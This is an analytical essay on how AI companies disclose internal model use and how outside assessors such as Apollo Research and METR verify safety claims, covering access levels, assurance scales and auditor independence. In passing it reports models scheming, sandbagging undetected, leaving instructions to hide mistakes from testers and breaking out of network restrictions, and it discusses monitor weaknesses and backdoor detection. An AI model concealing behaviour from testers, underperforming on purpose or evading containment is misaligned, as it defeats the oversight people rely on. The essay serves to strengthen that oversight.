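A company could make thousands of checkable claims, many of them useless. Charnock and colleagues sort the information they want about internal models into four categories and weigh the benefits of disclosing each against the risks.

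| Category | Examples | Main risks of disclosure | Public summary | Confidential detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to released models; benchmark scores; share of computing spent on running internal models | Reveals strategy; may push competitors to speed up | Model family, after a short delay; rough trends in computing | Exact allocation of computing; early notice of new model families |
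| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; share of pipeline changes that experts review | Reveals workflows; attracts criticism | Broad kinds of task | Specific pipelines; degree of autonomy |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; stress tests of them; scores on misalignment tests | Helps attackers or misaligned models evade safeguards | Alignment methods; an outline of the safeguards | Details of monitors; weaknesses that testers found |
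| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Exposes weak internal processes | An outline of rules and escalation | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Facts about a model's capabilities indicate how much harm it could do. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering, though they note that these benchmarks may soon be too easy to be informative. The share of computing that goes to internal models is more sensitive to disclose, because a competitor that saw it jump might feel compelled to automate its own research faster.

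Companies already publish some facts about internal usage. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. It is more informative to know how long models work without human steering, because an agent that runs unattended for days can do more damage before anyone notices than one that stops every few minutes.

Charnock and colleagues divide safety mitigations into alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations. A company can usually describe its alignment practices without revealing a weakness, but a description of a monitor might expose one. It is also worth asking how a company has stress-tested its safeguards, because such testing can find flaws. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several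 new vulnerabilities.

A company that must publish whatever it learns about its own governance processes may decide to learn less about them. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a company could point to a competitor's weaker governance as an excuse for not improving its own. They suggest that outside reviewers could keep some findings confidential, which would make companies less wary of scrutiny.

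Splitting each disclosure into a public summary and a confidential version is sensible, but summaries tend to leave out the parts that make a claim checkable. For example, "We use internal models for coding and research" gives no period or threshold, and it is hard to imagine what would refute it. The confidential version might include all seven parts, but the public would then have to rely on whoever has read it to check the claim.

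The same problem affects the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would put first because they offer large benefits at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do about them
- how the capabilities of internal models broadly differ from those of public ones
- what safety mitigations are in place
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

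Only the last question requires a numerical answer. An assessor could refute an answer to the third by finding that a monitor doesn't exist, but almost no discovery could refute a "broad" description of capabilities. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators can use their written reports if the claims prove inaccurate, but this reasoning applies only to reports specific enough to be proved wrong.

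### Measuring the automation of AI research

Outsiders particularly want to know how much of a company's AI research its models now do. As the share grows, people may have fewer chances to notice a fault before it reaches the next model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed ways to measure this share in a 2026 paper, which Charnock and colleagues draw on for several of their disclosures. One indicator is a shift of computing power and staff towards internal use. Others measure oversight, such as how long models work without being steered and what proportion of their changes people review. Counting incidents would show how often things go wrong.

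These measures need careful wording because a company's internal share of computing can rise when its internal use has not. A company that spends 20 units of computing on internal use and 80 on customers has an internal share of 20%. If customer demand falls to 47 units, the share rises to about 30%. Publishing the totals would clear this up, but companies guard them closely. Charnock and colleagues suggest normalised figures as a compromise, and a figure that compares each quarter's internal use with that of a fixed starting quarter would avoid this error.

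Productivity estimates are even harder to check. Anthropic has reported that its staff became four times as productive on average when they used Claude Mythos Preview. To check this, an assessor would need to know which tasks the figure covers, what the staff used before, and whether anyone timed the work or only asked staff for their impressions. Chen and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer with AI tools, contrary to expectations. Those tools are now old, so the result is weak evidence about Mythos, but it is a good reason to prefer timings to impressions.

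Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a later version of the review measure could track how many defects reviewers find. This would be more useful than the review rate alone, since reviewers who approve everything may not be reading closely. It would also be more embarrassing to publish because it could reveal gaps in oversight, as Chan and colleagues note. Charnock and colleagues therefore think it may belong in private reports to regulators.

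### The four claims Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess a set of specific claims about its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces OpenAI's list of four claims, which amount to the following:

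1. OpenAI's training gave the models no incentive to subvert these mechanisms.
2. Testers cannot provoke subversion, even with "strong" evaluations and red teaming.
3. No model has tried it while in use inside the company.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

Apollo's announcement phrases these as open questions, such as "whether training incentivizes subversion". OpenAI's version is easier to check because it makes assertions, which can be false. But all four sentences lack most of the seven parts, so the agreement has to specify the rest. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, the agreement restricts Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods.

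Apollo can test the claim about training because reward is a number. OpenAI has promised Apollo the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and whatever written reasoning is available. Apollo could collect the episodes in which a model deceived or disabled a monitor and compare their rewards with those of similar episodes in which it didn't. If the subversive episodes earned 0.8 on average and the others 0.6, training rewarded subversion and the claim is false. The opposite result would be weaker evidence, because the comparison would miss any subversion that nobody had recognised.

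Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* already gives some grounds for suspicion. It reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol often added instructions for its future iterations on how to conceal mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. This would count against the claim if the instructions, or the concealment they encouraged, helped the model earn more reward.

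A single successful attempt to elicit subversion would refute the second claim. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the company and Apollo found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several frontier models. A claim like this would probably have been false of those models, so it needs to specify which models it covers. It also needs to define "strong", perhaps by the hours of expert effort or the methods testers tried. Otherwise, a company could dismiss a successful attempt as unrealistic and count a weak attempt that failed as support. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that another assessor, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which should help show how strong those evaluations are.

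One logged attempt would also refute the third claim. If the claim covers all of 2026 and includes models under test, it already looks hard to defend, because the Hugging Face agents broke through the network restrictions meant to contain them. OpenAI could reasonably say that an evaluation isn't internal use, or that the claim covers a later period. Either answer would narrow the claim, and readers of Apollo's findings will need to know which applies.

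The third claim relies partly on the fourth. If Apollo finds no attempts, the value of that result depends on whether the logs are complete and how well the monitors work. Suppose models made three attempts and the monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each one. The monitors would miss all three 12.5% of the time. At a 90% chance of detection, that falls to 0.1%.

The fourth claim is about what would happen, so past records alone can't settle it. Apollo could instruct or train a model to attempt subversion and see whether OpenAI's monitors flag its reasoning. If the claim set a threshold, such as catching 95% of planted attempts, enough misses would show it was false. If the monitors caught all 60 of 60 attempts, Apollo could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than 5% of attempts of that kind. But a model acting on its own initiative may behave differently from one following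 instructions, and may not write down its intentions. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than Sol.

All four claims could therefore be shown false, as long as OpenAI and Apollo agree on definitions and thresholds beforehand. None can be proved true beyond the models, periods and tests that Apollo examines. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that limits on Apollo's access could also leave it unable to decide some of the claims, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as promising to list the questions it couldn't assess.

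### How a safety case joins claims together

OpenAI says these assessments complement its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

A safety case argues for one main claim about a particular use of an AI system. For an agent that works on the training pipeline, the claim might be that it can do this work next quarter with at most a 1% chance of sabotaging its successor. Narrower claims are meant to support the main one, and evidence such as logs and test results is meant to support those. At each level, the author has to explain why the lower claims, if true, would support the one above, and state any assumptions. A critic can then dispute the evidence and the steps in the argument separately.

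The pipeline agent's safety case could have two branches. The first would be the argument that the agent is unlikely to attempt sabotage, supported by the first three claims that Apollo is assessing. The second would be the argument that staff would catch an attempt before it did damage, supported by the fourth claim and the claims about logging and human review.

If there is a 5% chance that the agent attempts sabotage and a 10% chance that the controls miss it, multiplying the two gives a 0.5% chance of undetected sabotage, which is below 1%. But the multiplication needs its own justification, because the 10% has to apply to the sort of agent that would attempt sabotage. An agent deceptive enough to get through the tests on the first branch may also be good at evading monitors. If the controls would miss 60% of such an agent's attempts, the overall chance is 3% and the case fails, even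 though neither branch contained a false measurement.

A company can also use its safety case to decide when to issue a new report on its internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe an April 2026 proposal by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A developer would update its report whenever a change invalidated its published safety case, for example because a model had become more capable or had new opportunities to get round its controls. The report's length would depend on how much capability or risk had increased since the last one, with a comprehensive report after a large increase. If little had changed in a quarter, the developer might need to do little more than state that the previous safety case still holds.

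Charnock and colleagues would add any new use of models for privileged work, even if the developer thinks the existing case covers it. They also caution that such changes may be frequent enough to tempt companies to rush their reports or file them improperly. Another difficulty is that the company would usually decide whether its own argument had failed. It would have less discretion if the safety case stated its conditions in advance. For instance, if the case lapses as soon as any model gains access to the monitoring code, an assessor with the permission logs can check whether that has happened.

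## Access: what an outside assessor must be able to see

To check whether any model has gained access to a company's monitoring code, an assessor needs the permission logs. An assessor who has only a login to the model could test it for months and still not know. An assessor's access therefore determines which of a company's claims they could find false.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time to work. (The paper on disclosing internal deployments is a different one with the same first author.) More of one part can't fully make up for a lack of another. For example, an assessor with every document about a model may still miss a fault that shows up only in its internal calculations.

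### Three depths of access to a model

With black-box access, an assessor sends the model prompts and reads its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Customers can do much the same, but an assessor can also test models before release and test versions that aren't on sale. If the public version of a model refuses to write an exploit, a customer can't tell whether it could. An assessor can give the same request to a "helpful-only" copy, which the company hasn't trained to refuse, with the filters switched off. If that copy writes the exploit, the public's protection depends on the refusals and filters working.

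Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens (the word fragments that make up its output). This helps assessors detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model in a certain situation would type a command to delete its own logs once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box assessor who ran the situation 1,000 times would miss this about 90% of the time. A grey-box assessor can write out the command and look up the probability of each token. If the command has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, the assessor can multiply them to get the probability of the whole command, 1 in 10,000, without waiting for the model to type it. But this method only works for commands the assessor thinks to check.

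Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the assessor chooses. Fine-tuning can expose a model that underperforms on purpose. OpenAI found in adversarial tests that Astra could do this undetected. If a model's score on hacking tasks jumps after a very small amount of training on similar tasks, the model probably had the skill already.

White-box access lets an assessor read the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which measure how a small change to one number would alter the output), and train the model towards any goal. Black-box testing tends to miss backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is four words long and each could be any of 10,000 common words, there are 10¹⁶ possible triggers, far too many to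 try. An assessor who has some idea what the hidden behaviour is can use gradients to find which changes to the input make it more likely. This method may still fail, but Charnock and colleagues think black-box assessors will find backdoors very hard to detect even if they have the full training dataset.

### Records and staff

A thorough test of one model can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part as if it represented the whole. In the version they call portfolio blindness, an audit covers the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. A company may also have research models, copies adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than its products. An assessor can find these through records of computing power, which should cover every training run, but not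 through access to the flagship model, however deep.

Unreleased models can also change an estimate for the whole company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 reported that the company's AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, while METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), but nobody could have calculated the higher figure from public models.

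Logs can reveal what models did outside the assessor's own tests. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for hacking exercises in which its models had attacked real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The first search covered 141,006 runs and missed some transcripts. Anthropic itself found a fourth incident in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organization, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to reread. Fresh tests of the same models might never have reproduced the fourth incident.

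Documents can expose weak points that a company left out of its published account. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). An internal review is especially useful because staff may have recorded their doubts in it. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards. Security documents can also reveal a second kind of abstraction error, in which a company protects its public product well but leaves its training systems or stored weights exposed. Testing the product would not reveal this.

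Staff can explain how people apply the written rules. OpenAI's records would show that its evaluation continued after the alert of 27 June, but an assessor would have to ask the on-call staff why. They may have misread the alert or thought they had no authority to stop the test, and these problems have different remedies.

Outside assessors need time to use their access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious faults, but they can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones.

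After the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, their scope ran from 26 June to 13 July. This is longer than the single week Fortune reported and includes the date of the June alert, but most of their work concerned the last week of that period. They had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

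### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, duration and method in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion and what the auditor must assume. The readiness estimates date from January 2026, and the cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Methods | Readiness | What the auditor takes on trust |
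|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; written statements from the company | Private capability tests; limited red teaming; interviews with key staff | Achievable now | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; computing records; safety cases; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; targeted red teaming; comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
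| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; detailed logs; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure; full access for several independent teams | Checks on the chips themselves; unannounced inspections; attacks on the verification methods | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

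An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The system could still have a skill that takes more effort to draw out. An AAL-2 auditor can catch companies that are careless or report only their most favourable results, but would probably miss an entire training run that a company hid. An AAL-3 auditor should find large hidden runs if the computing records are good enough, though Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on the result in a very high-stakes situation.

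Auditors aim to rule out material deception only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues take this standard from arms control, where inspectors have to allow for a well-funded government trying to cheat. They think AAL-4 is infeasible today but might eventually be necessary to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

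For now, anyone relying on an outside assessment has to assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving the assessor. Relying on the assessment is still much safer than taking the company's word, because to deceive an assessor who reads logs and interviews staff, a company would have to falsify or hide records and count on several people to keep quiet.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

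On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. He also proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

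Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story that NDTV carried. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This should help METR learn about problems it didn't know to ask about.

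METR's access is measured against that of Anthropic's own risk teams, so METR sees only as much as Anthropic lets those teams see. If they lack an important record, METR probably lacks it too. But Anthropic would find it awkward to justify withholding something from METR that its own risk staff use every day.

METR is in the top tier of a three-tier scheme for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish more freely, and those in the top tier also get employee-like access. The embedded team's work is separate from METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, which began in August. Anthropic co-founder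 Sam McCandlish distinguished the two in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, and he argues that six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of material. He is right that they can't cover everything, but if Anthropic can't predict where METR will look, its staff have to be careful in all their work.

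### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The main difference from Anthropic's arrangement with METR is that OpenAI assigned each assessor a subject and tailored the access to it.

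| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models would covertly subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can talk to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
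| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and test episodes, and monitoring records from that run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves all of these in advance |

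Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee with a concern about a manager from calling. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, contrasts the pilot with METR's own standard, which says assessors would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

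OpenAI describes the pilot as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the claims under assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that in outside assessments generally, developers may engage assessors at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce useful results.

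Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers all four assessors credible, but says it doesn't fulfill Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its obligations under the voluntary White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger.

The critics are right about the pledge, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues, but the pilot can still be useful. Apollo can find out whether training rewarded subversion by looking at the rewards, without reading all of Slack. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is examining, so it can pursue surprises there. The pilot is weakest at finding problems missing from OpenAI's list of concerns, which in June might not have included the agents' improvised message board.

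### Where the arrangements fall on the scale

Placing these arrangements on the assurance scale takes some judgement, because each level combines several features and a real arrangement can have features of more than one level. The terms of an arrangement set only the highest level it can reach, because assessors can use excellent access badly.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic could support an AAL-2 assessment. It gives broad access to internal systems and staff, well beyond the tests and written statements of AAL-1. It falls short of AAL-3, which requires white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. Anthropic has kept model architecture off limits, and the assessors are six people from one organisation, whereas Brundage and colleagues envisage a much larger team of lead auditors and subcontractors. SecureBio's review of a single chapter is closer to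 AAL-1, though narrower than that level normally requires.

Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI lies between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Four months of work with unreleased checkpoints, training records and monitoring systems resembles AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor also examines how the company makes decisions and interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product. OpenAI also controls which staff and models Apollo sees, which is a problem because AAL-2 conclusions depend on representative samples. Apollo might reach something like AAL-2 confidence about its four claims, but it could support only an AAL-1 conclusion about the company.

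METR's and Transluce's assessments at OpenAI also look like AAL-1 at the level of the company, though METR will examine the one training run it covers in much more depth than AAL-1 requires. Goodfire may look deeper into the models than the others, but its work doesn't belong on the scale because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and an audit has to give assurance to someone else.

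### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta have let outsiders examine internal models, but for less time. They took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March and included access to the models' unedited reasoning. A month of testing with some non-public information is roughly AAL-1.

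Google doesn't appear to have announced an embedded programme by December 2026. It gave the US government access to its Gemini 4 Argon model before general release, according to El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?*. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that laboratories share models for review up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about as long as the EU code's 20 business days, so reviewers could do more than run their standard tests. But a review tied to release would miss purely internal models and most of training.

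It is unclear how much access Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) will give outside assessors. Both signed the White House Accord, as Google did, but signing it doesn't establish what an assessor will be able to see. Google DeepMind and xAI also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but that doesn't commit them to admitting evaluators.

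### Trade secrets and security

Companies have reasonable grounds for limiting some access. The information that best explains a model's risks may also be a valuable trade secret, and several AI companies may use the same assessor, as at least four competing companies have done with METR. Its staff could unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another by knowing which approaches have worked. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

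Deeper access to a model also increases the damage that a leak or a dishonest assessor could do. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and white-box access could let someone reconstruct some or all of its weights. Someone with a helpful-only copy could use it to plan a cyberattack. Assessors are also targets. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

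Most of these risks depend on how the company provides access. An assessor can analyse a model through an interface that returns activations or probabilities while the weights stay on the company's servers. Companies can issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each assessor to the records the task requires, and log every file the assessor opens. In a pilot at OpenAI that ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine internal code and documentation. OpenAI had staff accompany them and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers still found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, so tight security doesn't have to prevent useful work.

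These safeguards take staff time, and a company may have few people who know how to set them up. Standard terms would shorten negotiations, and a company can appoint one person to coordinate the assessor's requests. The assessor's tests also need protection from the company. If a company can watch the tests, it can train its next model to pass them, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe.

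Companies considering a merger often let a small "clean team" examine confidential data, and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Anthropic could let one or two METR staff examine its most sensitive secrets, such as its model architecture, on the same basis. The architecture may matter for safety. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in internal calculations and less in writing, monitors that read the written reasoning would become less reliable. A clean team could report whether the design had this effect without describing the design to anyone else.

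A company can protect a secret in this way and still let someone check it, so confidentiality is a better reason to restrict what assessors publish than to restrict what they see. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as they do in other kinds of audit, and want a fair process for settling disputes. Unlike the public, an assessor often knows that a particular log exists. If the company refuses even after the assessor offers to read the log on its premises, the assessor has good reason to treat the refusal as a bad sign.

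## Independence: who chooses the assessor, who pays and who may publish

A company that gives an assessor every log they ask for can still influence the result. It can choose an assessor with a reputation for leniency, hint that a harsh report will end the contract, ask only about its best-run system, or block publication of an unwelcome report. An assessor's independence therefore depends on who selects the assessor, pays for the work, sets the questions and decides what to publish.

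The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own assessors, which experts told Reuters is a concern. Control over the questions is more divided, since OpenAI chose which training run METR would examine, but METR sets its own priorities within it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence that these powers matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average,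 while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed these terms for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

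To measure honesty under the old terms, the researchers also repeated readings at some of the other plants without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very low reading would have attracted more attention. Under the new terms, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

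The same audit firms told the truth more often under the new terms, when the plant neither chose nor paid them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself. The new terms therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed because the researchers introduced them as a package. It also measured something that a second person can measure again ten days later with the same equipment, and the regulator involved could shut a plant down. Nobody can repeat a measurement like that for the chance that a model will sabotage its successor. The result applies better to claims about, for example, the share of pipeline changes that engineers reviewed, since a second assessor could draw another sample of the records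 and compare the answers.

### Shopping for a pass

Gujarat's plants could look for an auditor willing to write whatever the plants wanted. A company can benefit from shopping around even when every assessor is honest, because honest assessors sometimes miss problems.

In the earlier example, 95% of adequate companies and 20% of inadequate ones pass a check. If an inadequate company hires three assessors, each with an independent 20% chance of passing it, the chance that all three fail it is 0.8³, or about 51%, so it gets at least one pass about 49% of the time. An adequate company that hires three almost always gets at least one. If companies publish only their passes, a pass should raise a listener's belief that the company is adequate from 50% to about 67%, compared with 83% for a pass on a single check.

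| What the audience learns | Adequate companies | Inadequate companies | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company passed its only check | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| The company passed at least one of three checks | Almost 100% | 49% | 67% |
| The company passed at least one of ten checks | Almost 100% | 89% | 53% |
| The company passed exactly one of three checks | 0.7% | 38% | 2% |

With ten attempts, a published pass provides about as much evidence as the company's own word. The bottom row shows how much the unpublished results matter. A listener who knew that the company had failed the other two checks would be almost certain that it was inadequate, but one who didn't know would probably still believe the 83% figure.

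The calculation assumes that the three assessors' errors are independent. If they all ran the same tests, they would tend to miss the same faults, and hiring more of them would help an inadequate company less. But a company that knows which assessors are lenient can have a better chance of passing than calculated here.

A company can shop for a favorable assessment only if it can suppress unfavorable ones. Anthropic can do this with assessors in its lowest tier, such as SecureBio, because they need its approval to publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review. Testing a new assessor on a small job before trusting it with more secrets makes sense, but it also gives the assessor a reason to be agreeable on that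 job. If Anthropic then gives the assessor more access, the public can't tell whether it did so because the work was careful or because it liked the conclusions.

A public register of assessments would reduce this problem at little expense. The company would list each assessment before it began, naming the assessor and the subject, so that readers could notice if a report never appeared. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. A register would make failed assessments harder to hide, but it wouldn't stop a company from choosing lenient assessors.

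### Who pays, and who might later

Arthur Andersen, the standard example of a compromised auditor, audited the American energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) say in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. The consulting work worsened Andersen's conflict of interest, since a dispute over the accounts could have cost it those fees as well as the audit. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

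Payment can also influence an assessor's judgement even when no one overlooks fraud. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies that issue the debt and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake.

AI companies are starting to hire assessors with other commercial interests. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Readers of Faculty's findings will want to know what other business Accenture does with Anthropic. The interpretability company Goodfire is both an assessor of OpenAI and a possible acquisition. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI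 considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal presumably means Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI, but the possibility of a later offer is still a conflict of interest that both companies should disclose.

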